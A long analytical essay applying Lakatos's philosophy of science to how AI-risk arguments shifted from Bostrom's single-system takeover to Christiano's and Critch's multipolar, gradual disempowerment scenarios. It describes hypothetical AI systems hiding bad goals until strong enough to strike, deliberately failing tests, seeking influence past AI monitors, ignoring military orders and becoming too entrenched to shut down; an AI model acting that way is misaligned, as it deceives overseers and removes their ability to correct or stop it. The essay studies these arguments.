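# From one dominant AI to collective and gradual disempowerment: how the capability premise of the AI risk argument changed

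## The capability premise, and how Lakatos tells a revised theory from an abandoned one

Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end humanity or leave people alive with no say over their future. They usually reason in three steps. First, AI systems will become very capable. Second, their aims may be wrong, because developers do not know how to make sure a system pursues what they intended. Third, humanity may therefore lose control of its future and never get it back.

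The capability premise is the part of the AI risk argument about what AI systems will be able to do, as distinct from what they will want. It can be false even if the claims about what they will want are true. A system with terrible aims but modest abilities could cause trouble, but it would not threaten the human species.

"Very capable" leaves a good deal open, though. Capable of what, compared with whom, and does the claim concern one system or all of them? Writers on AI risk have filled the gap in three main ways:

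- The single-system premise is the claim that one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.
- The collective premise is the claim that AI systems taken together could permanently disempower humanity (end its ability to command resources or steer its future), whether or not any one of them could.
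- The replacement premise is the claim that AI could outcompete people in nearly all the roles on which human influence rests.

Bostrom based his 2014 case on the single-system premise, and later writers proposed versions based on the collective or the replacement premise. Advocates may have retreated from a claim that no longer looked plausible, or they may have noticed that the conclusion had never needed so strong a claim. To choose between these readings, we need a way to tell a theory that its holders have repaired from one they have dropped while keeping the name. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who taught at the London School of Economics, developed the best-known method.

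### The core and the belt

Lakatos set out his method in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He was trying to fix Karl Popper's philosophy of science, which held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. On a simple reading of Popper, scientists should give up a theory once such an observation arrives, but they often keep it. Astronomers knew that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain, yet by Lakatos's count, eighty-five years passed between when they accepted this as an anomaly and when they accepted it as a refutation of Newton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he thought they were right to wait, even though Newton turned out to be wrong.

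Waiting can be reasonable because no prediction follows from a theory alone. To predict where a planet will be tonight from Newton's laws, an astronomer also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved, and some assumptions about how telescopes work. Let C be the central theory, A all these auxiliary assumptions and O the predicted observation. The astronomer reasons that if C and A are true, O will occur. If O does not occur, he can infer that C and A are not both true, but he cannot determine by logic alone whether the fault lies in C, in A or in both.

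Lakatos proposed that scientists settle this by a decision. They put certain claims into a *hard core* and agree not to blame them when a prediction fails. Instead, they adjust or replace the auxiliary assumptions, which form a *protective belt* around the core. A series of theories with the same core makes up a *research programme*, and Lakatos wanted philosophers to judge whole programmes instead of single theories. A good programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a rough plan for building the belt. Newton, for example, started with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed Sun. He knew this model was false, since his own third law forbids a fixed Sun, and he knew roughly what would have to replace it: a Sun and planet orbiting their common centre of gravity, then several planets, then planets with size, and so on.

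Lakatos used an imaginary planet to illustrate how scientists shield the core. A physicist before Einstein's time calculates the planet's path from Newton's laws, but the planet strays from it. He keeps the laws and proposes that a second planet, too small for any existing telescope to detect, is pulling the first off course. He works out its mass and orbit so that an astronomer can build a bigger telescope and look for it. The telescope shows nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust may be hiding the second planet. When a satellite sent to detect the cloud finds none, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

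The essay gives this story two endings. In the first, nothing is ever found and everybody forgets the episode. Some thirty pages later, Lakatos describes the same example as a progressive one, in which each prediction eventually comes true. The physicist makes the same moves in both versions, so only later observations can show whether those moves were brilliant or merely stubborn.

### Progressive and degenerating change

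Lakatos's definitions apply to a series of theories, in which scientists produce each new theory by adding assumptions to the last one, or reinterpreting its terms, to deal with an anomaly. Each theory must keep the unrefuted content of its predecessor. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact, and *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions are confirmed. A series is *progressive* if it is both, and *degenerating* otherwise. Lakatos required new content at every step but only occasional confirmation.

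This test depends mainly on what counts as "novel". Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to work out when and where a comet would return, and it came back as he had calculated. Nobody could have predicted this without Newton's theory. At first Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if nobody had observed it before the prediction. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* notes that he later included facts that people already knew but that the change in the theory was not designed to explain. The relaxed version suits arguments about AI better, because people revise these arguments while watching the technology develop and so already know about many of the developments.

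Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism, which is closer to the present subject than planets are because it also makes forecasts about whole societies. Marxists expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrially developed society, then explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia. They expected no conflicts of interest between socialist countries, then explained the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos complained that all of these explanations came after the event and none led to the discovery of anything new. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had helped to build the Stalinist state in Hungary before it imprisoned him, but his complaint is clear enough to reuse.

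Lakatos distinguished three ways a repair to a theory can be *ad hoc*, a phrase he always meant as a reproach. The new theory may predict nothing that the old one did not. It may make new predictions, none of which comes true. Or the repair may yield new predictions that come true and still be only a patch, with no connection to the programme's plan. He thought that much of the social psychology of his day consisted of such patches, unrelated to one another, some of which happened to yield a correct prediction.

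Lakatos also objected to repairs that make a theory claim less, and he called them merely semantic when they removed a conflict with the evidence by reinterpreting the theory's terms. If one AI system could disempower humanity, then AI systems taken together could too, but the reverse does not follow. Anyone who moves from the single-system premise to the collective premise therefore claims less about what AI can do, and by Lakatos's standard must also make a new prediction.

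Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme because it might recover, so a finding of degeneration doesn't by itself require them to abandon it. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in lecture slides, describes staying as a high-risk choice that can still be rational, and adds that critics seized on this concession because it seemed to give up the strictness Lakatos had promised. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* similarly says that Lakatos had no rule for when to abandon a programme that a rival is outperforming, and that he thought people can make such judgements only in hindsight.

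One verdict from Lakatos's own school was later reversed. In 1974 a paper by Urbach, written with Lakatos's active help, classed the programme that explains group differences in IQ by environment as degenerating, at least in comparison with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later the discovery of the Flynn effect showed large differences in IQ between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme was then doing better than its rival, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The versions of the AI risk argument discussed here are at most about twelve years old, so any verdict on them could be reversed in the same way.

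### Whether a core can change

Godfrey-Smith summarises Lakatos as saying that the hard core, a fixed list of claims, never changes. That holds for a mature programme, because anyone who gives up its core has given up the programme. Lakatos expected this to happen sometimes, and wrote that a core may crumble once the programme stops anticipating novel facts.

In a footnote, Lakatos conceded that a programme's core does not arrive "fully armed like Athene from the head of Zeus". It takes shape slowly, through a long period of trial and error, which he left out of his essay. Defenders of the later AI arguments could fairly cite this footnote against the charge of retreat. Perhaps the argument had no settled core yet in 2014, and the single-system premise was one of the ideas its advocates were trying out. But this reply would excuse almost any change, so a defender would have to show from what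 advocates wrote at the time that they held the premise tentatively.

The essay also describes a programme that survived because scientists altered one of its central concepts. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. The measurements often disagreed, and for a century his followers blamed impure samples. A new notion of a pure element rescued the idea. Rutherford's school recognised that two pure elements may behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical means. Lakatos described this as stretching a concept and called it highly creative. So changing what a key term means need not be an evasion, provided that the change leads to new results. Whether the same holds when "AI" in the capability premise comes to mean a population of systems instead of one depends on what the later versions of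 the argument produce.

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, objected to the idea of a fixed core. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he replaced research programmes with "research traditions", which, according to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he claimed were much less rigid. Ideas can move in and out of a tradition's core, according to lecture slides from NYU, and a later theory may cover less ground than an earlier one. Laudan also cared less than Lakatos about novel predictions and did not much mind ad hoc repairs. He judged a tradition by how many problems it had solved and how fast it was solving more.

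By Laudan's standard, people could replace the single-system premise and still be working in the same tradition, whereas by Lakatos's they would have started a new programme if the premise belonged to the core. Laudan's account fits the untidy history of ideas better, but there is no agreed way to count problems (is the motion of the planets one problem, or one for each planet?). That is a serious weakness in a debate about AI, where each side would count differently. Lakatos's tests are harsher and easier to apply. They are the better tool for this history, as long as one remembers that "the core changed" is partly a result of how he describes research programmes.

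### Applying the method to a risk argument

Applying these ideas to the argument about AI risk is an analogy, but Lakatos would not have objected in principle. He noted that the ideas of progressive and degenerating change could serve for "any sort of rational discussion", and he had already accused a philosophical programme of degenerating. This was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic that would show how far evidence supports a theory. Carnap's project did not aim to predict observations, so Lakatos could not fault its predictions. He objected that Carnap had begun by asking how facts support scientific theories and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

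The analogy is still loose, because nobody has declared an official core for the AI risk argument. Its versions come from different authors, who did not all set out to repair one another's work, so which claims belong to the core must itself be argued. If the core is the claim that one AI system could come to dominate the world, then anyone who now argues from many systems has left the programme. If it is the claim that AI could become capable enough for humanity to lose control permanently, then the single system was part of the protective belt, and replacing it is an ordinary revision. A critic will be tempted by the narrow core and an advocate by the broad one, and either can get the verdict they want by choosing the core afterwards. It is safer to check whether each author's conclusion still follows without the claim, and whether the author said in advance that the claim could be dropped.

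The AI risk argument also differs from an astronomical prediction in claiming only that something could happen. An astronomer who predicts where a planet will be on a given date can be proved wrong on that date. The claim that AI could disempower humanity isn't refuted if disempowerment hasn't happened yet, and if events did prove the claim, there might be nobody left to record the result. Researchers can instead test the intermediate claims about how fast capabilities grow, how widely they spread among developers, and what AI systems do when they have the opportunity.

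A scientific theory that claims less is usually a worse theory, but weakening a premise improves an argument for precautions if the premise still supports the conclusion, because less has to be true for the precautions to be worthwhile. A change to the premise may therefore look bad by Lakatos's tests and still be sensible as advice. Each such change needs to be checked to see whether the new premise still supports the conclusion.

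To keep the comparison fair, the same five questions go to every version of the argument:

1. Who gains power? It might be one AI system, many copies of one system, a mixed population of different systems, or the companies and governments that run them.
2. Over whom is the advantage measured? A system could be far ahead of unaided human beings and only slightly ahead of the next AI system, which those human beings might also be using.
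3. What capability does the argument need? Winning a conflict against all the world's governments is one standard, and doing most people's jobs more cheaply than they can is another.
4. Does the argument need power-seeking, that is, AI systems gaining or keeping power in ways that their designers did not intend?
5. What observation would count against it? The answer should be something that people could see before the disaster, and the author should be willing to name it before anyone has looked.

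## Bostrom, 2014: one system gains a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom (2014) made the best-known case for the single-system premise in *Superintelligence*, written while he directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He began by comparing humans with gorillas. Human brains are somewhat better, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them. If people build machines with far more general intelligence than their own, humanity could end up in the gorillas' position.

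The argument runs through several chapters and has six steps:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, so progress feeds on itself (chapter 4).
2. The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence is therefore likely to be quick (chapter 4).
3. Some project is ahead when this happens, and a quick passage turns a small lead into a huge one (chapter 5).
4. The lead gives the project, or the AI system itself, a decisive strategic advantage (chapters 5 and 6).
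5. The system uses its advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top (chapters 5 and 6).
6. The system's goals then settle what happens to humanity, and those goals could easily leave no room for people (chapters 7 and 8).

Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and he did not claim that AI was close to a breakthrough.

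### How progress could feed on itself

In Bostrom's definition, the takeoff starts when a machine matches the intellectual ability of one representative adult who has the information and tools of 2014. It ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of everyone alive. In between, the system may pass a "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it do. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

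Bostrom explained the speed of a takeoff with two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. A takeoff is therefore faster if optimization power rises or recalcitrance falls, and Bostrom gave reasons to expect both around the human level. Optimization power would rise because a promising project attracts money and researchers, and later because the system adds its own labour. Recalcitrance could fall because much of the text and hardware the system needs would already exist. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's pace, and that masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project could also buy more computers. If the first human-level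 program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would pay for thousands of times as much computing power, though a program that already needed a supercomputer would be much harder to scale up.

A worked model in chapter 4 illustrates how quickly this feedback could increase intelligence. Let I be the system's intelligence and c the constant effort that people apply from outside. Suppose the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence, so that recalcitrance is 1/I. Intelligence then grows at the rate c × I, and Bostrom set c so that it doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of progress in computing. At the crossover, the system's own effort, which he set equal to I, equals c. From then on, intelligence grows at the rate (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable.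 The equation gives infinite intelligence at 18 months, but Bostrom noted that physical limits would intervene before then.

Bostrom offered the model as an illustration, and its dramatic result depends on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, the result is ordinary exponential growth. He admitted that nobody knew how recalcitrance would change and that he could not exclude a slow takeoff, but he judged a fast or moderate one more likely.

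### Why takeoff speed carries the argument

Whether a quick takeoff would give one project control of the world depends on its lead over the others, so Bostrom asked how far behind the nearest rival would be. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop and estimated the gap between them at 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human being, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the second project starts. If it lasts months or years, the projects may or may not overlap, and if it lasts decades, several will probably go through it together.

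Some simple arithmetic, which does not appear in the book, shows how much depends on speed. Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the rival is L months behind. The rival is now where the leader was L months ago, and the leader has doubled its capability L/d times since. The leader is therefore 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival. For a lag of six months, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
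|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |

The rival is six months behind in every row. The leader is somewhat more capable than the rival at the slowest rate and 64 times as capable at the fastest.

The formula holds only under three assumptions. The first is that capability can be measured on one scale. A system might be far ahead at programming and behind at persuasion, and we could not use a ratio on that scale to predict who would win a conflict. The second is that the rival does not steal or copy the leader's work. If it takes enough to cut its lag to one month, the leader is only twice as capable, even if capability doubles monthly. The third is that both projects grow at the same rate, so the ratio never changes.

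Bostrom expected the projects' growth rates to differ, because the leader reaches the crossover first. If two projects follow the curve from his model and stay six months apart, then when the leader reaches the crossover it is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, and a year later it is 2.3 times as capable. Seventeen months after the crossover the ratio is about 8, and less than four weeks after that it is about 70.

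Bostrom made the same point with an example of a moderate takeoff that lasts one year, with nine months from the human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months before the second project, it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the second project reaches the crossover. Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first rider starts down the other side.

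Bostrom's argument required progress to speed up late enough, and sharply enough, for the leader to get far ahead before anyone could react. It did not require a takeoff of hours or days, although readers often remember the book that way. Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel later criticised the assumption that capability would jump discontinuously.

### From a lead to control of the world

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination, so a large lead alone does not qualify. A catastrophe requires less, because an AI system could end humanity's future by destroying civilisation and perishing with it, even if it could never have ruled the world.

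To connect intelligence with power, Bostrom described six "superpowers" in chapter 6: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Each gives a system some influence over the world outside its computer. Through hacking, for instance, it could obtain money and control of military robots. Improving intelligence matters most, since a system with that skill can use it to acquire the other five. He suggested that a superintelligence might be smart compared with us in the way that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

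The beetle comparison is between a superintelligence and unaided people, but to dominate the world, a system must also beat people who have the second-best AI system. Bostrom's takeover scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that the superintelligence has no peers yet. The scenario therefore depends on the case in chapter 5 for a widening lead. Without that case, it shows only what a superintelligence could do to a world that has no others.

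Step 5 is about what the leader does with its advantage. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton's two main powers: it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The concept is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that this could be good, bad or neutral. A badly run country can lose ground to its neighbours, and its people can leave or copy a better system from abroad. A bad singleton is dangerous because these remedies require a society outside its control, and there would be none.

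One near-precedent is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thought that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. It did not set out to conquer the world. People rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, they feel bound by rules, and they are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out. They also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each member has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom argued that none of this need restrain an AI system, which might value resources without limit and would have no factions if it were a single unified agent. His argument shows only that an AI system may lack the human reasons for restraint. He explained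 why a system would want power at all separately, in his account of AI goals.

### The treacherous turn and the missing second try

That account, in chapters 7 and 8, combines the decisive strategic advantage with two further claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals have similar reasons to acquire resources and remove threats to themselves. Humans may be a threat to such a system, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Bostrom concluded that humanity could quickly become extinct if the first superintelligence had a goal like calculating pi and could dominate the world. In a 2014 series on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher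 called the chapter that reaches this conclusion the most important in the book and expected critics to attack some of its reasoning as weak.

Bostrom argued that developers can't establish that a system is safe by keeping it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it cooperates. A clever enough system with bad goals also has a reason to cooperate, because cooperation gets it released. In what he called the treacherous turn, such a system behaves well while it is weak, and better still as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike and form a singleton. He imagined decades in which driverless cars have fewer accidents and military robots kill fewer bystanders as their software improves. People learn from this that smarter AI is safer AI, which is true only until a system is strong enough to turn against them.

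An AI can turn against its sponsor without having planned to from the start. Bostrom described a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first, it can do so only by being useful and pleasant. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would do the job more reliably. Nobody can stop it if it already has a decisive strategic advantage, and if it doesn't, it may hide the idea until it does.

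The capability premise determines when the treacherous turn happens. A system that waits until it can win must expect to be able to win one day, and in Bostrom's version it expects to win alone. A system that will always face rivals of similar strength may never be able to stop pretending safely, or it may need allies.

The treacherous turn also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of good goals, because Bostrom would expect a system to behave well whether its goals were good or bad. This may resemble Lakatos's example of astronomers who fail to find a predicted planet and suppose that a cloud of dust is hiding it. But Bostrom also said that a system with bad goals might under-report its progress and deliberately fail some of its harder tests, and researchers can look for that in systems much too weak to take over anything. The capability premise is easier to test than claims about hidden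 goals. Bostrom thought that several projects would probably go through a slow takeoff together, so slow progress and short lags between developers would be evidence against a single winner.

Bostrom's claim that humanity gets only one try also depends on the premise. He called a failure malignant if it causes an existential catastrophe, and observed that the number of malignant failures will be either zero or one. In most engineering, people can learn from failures. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied the crashes and designers built better aircraft. A hostile singleton would prevent such learning, since it could stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. If several comparable systems existed and one went wrong, people might use the others to contain it and then learn from the mistake. Anyone arguing that humanity would still get only one try would have to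 show that the systems fail together or that no one could reverse their combined effects.

### Hanson's objection

When the book came out, the economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to the third step. He agreed that machines would eventually do almost all mental tasks better than people. But he found it hard to believe in a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts with a machine weaker than one person with ordinary tools and within weeks has one that can take over the world.

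Hanson based this on his view that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind does by combining a large number of separate modules. He argued that a system good at many things probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place where a brilliant team can improve it. He compared Bostrom's project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines forging it in his shop and having the whole town bow to him. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had also never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

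Feedback does not refute Hanson's objection, because it may help everybody. If better software makes it easier to write better software, it does so for the leader's rivals as well, and they start with most of the world's programmers and computers. A project that keeps its improvements secret cannot sell them, so it gives up the revenue that would have paid for its growth. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also cited research on innovation, which he takes to show that most progress comes from many small steps and only occasionally from a bigger one. He thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but that forecast is separate from the objection, since AI could arrive much sooner and still grow across many firms at once.

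Bostrom had anticipated part of this in chapter 5. He accepted that followers can copy a leader, and that a government may tax the leader, seize its assets or break it up. He argued that copying gets harder once the gap is wide enough, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. The leader may have moved to methods its rivals' systems cannot use, and may be able to sabotage its competitors or stop information leaking to them. An AI system also avoids some problems that slow large organisations, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it has no resentful employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

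These reasons explain why a large lead might last and grow, but they explain less about how a project gets one, which was Hanson's question. Bostrom's answer relied on the crossover, where the first system to do most of its own improvement benefits from that work before anyone else can. Whether this is enough to create a large lead depends on how much one system's labour adds to what the rest of the world is already doing, which neither Bostrom nor Hanson quantified. Hanson's point about revenue is weaker against a state-backed project, and Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project that seemed close to a takeoff. Hanson also overstated the speed Bostrom's argument required when he wrote that much of the book rests on a takeover within a few weeks, since Bostrom's six-month lead produced a winner in a takeoff that lasted a year. But Hanson's main objection applies to the slower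 version too, because a year is still very little time for one project to out-innovate everyone else combined.

### The multipolar chapter and the "whimpers"

Bostrom devoted Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes, in which several superintelligent agencies compete and none dominates. He included them because some people hoped that competition among AI systems would keep each of them in check, and because such a world might come about whether or not anyone wanted it.

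The chapter begins by comparing workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, because cars and tractors had replaced them. If machines become cheaper and better than people at almost every job, wages could likewise fall below what a person needs to live. Unlike horses, people own capital and can organise politically, which gives them some protection. Bostrom estimated that the owners of capital receive about 30% of the world's income. If machines did the work, that share would approach 100% of a vastly larger total, and even modest savings could become a fortune.

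These protections may not last. Machines that invest better than people would come to own almost the whole economy, although human wealth could still grow in absolute terms. If the machines also found ways to transfer people's wealth to themselves, people could lose what they had left very quickly. Competition might also change the machines themselves. In an extreme case Bostrom described, systems without consciousness prevail because they are more efficient, leaving a thriving economy with nobody to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". All of this could happen without any AI system defeating humanity. Bostrom had in effect described the replacement premise ten years before other writers built a risk argument on it.

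Bostrom had already considered slow disasters in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted existential catastrophes into four types: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* describes bangs as relatively sudden extinction and crunches as the permanent loss of humanity's chance to advance, though people survive. Whimpers are slow, and Moore (2016), in a popular summary of the paper, describes them as humanity running into long-term limits on its expansion or on what it means to be human. Moore's summary lists AI among both the bangs and the shrieks. The shrieks include permanent rule by a badly designed superintelligence and permanent rule by a few people who control the first superintelligence.

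Defenders of the later arguments can fairly cite all this as evidence that the field never thought only of one AI taking over, but the multipolar chapter comes three chapters after the argument for doom and is not part of that argument. Bostrom also doubted that a multipolar world would last. It could still become a singleton if a second breakthrough let one of the remaining powers pull ahead, if groups of AI systems wholly devoted to a shared goal outgrew human organisations, or if the competing powers united by treaty. After a breakthrough, even a lead of a few days could be enough, because superintelligent researchers might work thousands or millions of times faster than human ones.

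Bostrom even saw the slow catastrophes as a reason to favour unified control. In 2005 he argued that a singleton could steer evolution away from paths that lead to dystopia, which competing agents might be unable to do. He thought a good singleton could correct the drift among many agents, but that there would be no remedy if a single AI system with the wrong goals took control.

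## Christiano and Critch, 2019–2021: many systems and no sudden jump

Bostrom described a world of competing AI systems in 2014 but did not rest his case on it. Five years later Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI on getting AI systems to follow human intentions, built an argument for catastrophe on such a world. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that failure would probably not match the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He told two stories in which companies and governments already use AI systems across society, and added that none of his concerns was new.

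### Getting what you measure

The first story starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work, but this method can't be used to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Likewise, a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevention, and people's wealth on paper is easier to measure than their control over resources. Trial and error already favours the measurable goals, and Christiano expected machine learning to increase this advantage because it lets people search through far more strategies.

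He then imagined institutions that rely on this kind of search. Companies use it to raise profits, police forces to reduce complaints, and legislators to look as if they are solving problems. For a while, these measures roughly match what people care about. As the search gets more powerful, it finds ways to improve the measures while defeating their purpose, such as suppressing complaints or manipulating customers. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers only make them believe that they have succeeded. People still think and talk about the future they want, but this has less and less effect on it. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Bostrom also used the word "whimper" for slow catastrophes.

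Christiano assumed here that AI-driven trial and error steers institutions better than human reasoning does. No system has to be able to win a war or even plan a takeover. He also assumed little about motive, since each system pursues the measure its developers gave it and none needs to want power.

### Influence-seeking and the correlated breakdown

Christiano's second story adds a more dangerous motive, the pursuit of influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies, or ways of turning observations into actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation will try to score well, because developers deploy systems that do. Training therefore keeps it, along with any policies that really aim at what the developers wanted.

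Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking systems would appear. They might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers improve their systems gradually, and a system might acquire roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

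Influence-seekers would be hard to remove, since they have the same reason to seem nice as the system in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Monitoring works only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the monitors have to be AI systems too, and training them may produce more influence-seekers.

At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful, apart from occasional failures such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, influence-seekers gain more by being well placed after a collapse than by continuing to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes the first few failures. These failures expose other systems to conditions unlike those in their training,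 and those systems fail too. Christiano also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and their automated forces ignore it.

This story assumes much more than the first. The systems understand the world in detail, outthink whoever monitors them, and run so much of the economy, the police and the armed forces that people can't manage without them. Many also seek power. But Christiano's story doesn't require them to conspire, because a single shock can change all their incentives at once. It doesn't require a jump in capability either, since people can lose control suddenly after a period in which AI systems have improved quite steadily.

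### People against AI systems as a whole

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals, while Christiano compared AI systems as a whole with people. If a hundred companies each ran an equally capable AI system, none would have a lead, so Bostrom's argument wouldn't apply. But if each system could outthink its human supervisors, people would already be in the position Christiano feared. The lags between competing projects, which mattered so much to Bostrom, don't affect Christiano's comparison.

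In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave several reasons why people might fall behind AI. AI systems could be very numerous, think very quickly and learn from far more data about their own field than any person has seen. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand the field it will work in. He expected AI to take over much of that job too, which would let people deploy systems in fields that nobody understood.

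With many comparable systems, though, people might use the good ones against the bad. If only ten of the hundred sought influence, the other ninety could help to expose and contain them. Christiano's story therefore works only if most of the systems, or at least the ones people would turn to for help, also seek influence. They might well do so if developers train them all in similar ways. Christiano claimed less than Bostrom about what any one system could do, but his argument depends on bad aims spreading more widely.

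Christiano didn't rule out the older scenario. He wrote that if the takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory before AI had spread through society. So he and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how fast progress would be. Christiano was still scared of a takeoff that lasted several years, though he put the expected damage lower than his stories might suggest. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he estimated that a failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure is an average over good and bad outcomes, so it is not his probability of extinction.

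### The production web

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, moved further from the assumption of a single dominant AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he told several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

In the main story, technology companies sell a tool that studies a firm's finances and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms negotiate faster than others and increasingly trade with each other. Before long, a group of automated firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and a new kind of robotic manufacturing can supply everything they need without outside firms. Critch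 called this group the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of its companies, and the workers retire on generous terms.

The web sells people many goods at very low prices. Regulators can't work out how, because the firms now pay one another in digital currencies and leave no records that people can audit. Lawyers can't show harm under the legal standard of consumer welfare, because consumers have never had so much. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the firms' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

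Critch then changed the details. In one variant, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Both variants end in the same way. Critch called this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome even if someone interferes with one participant, and whichever participants carry out each step. He compared it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, he soon rejoins the others, and the group gets there whoever is in front.

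Competition keeps the production web moving in the same direction by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones, and people produce slowly. Fixing or closing one company therefore achieves little, because another will take its place. Critch wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce the competitive pressure and to make each AI system safe.

He applied the same idea to war. In his example, two countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates with everything they have, and one false alarm kills everybody. The result is the same if human officers read the alarm but have orders to retaliate. He also did not tie the idea to a slow takeoff. In his fastest story, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and later give away houses, which keeps the public happy.

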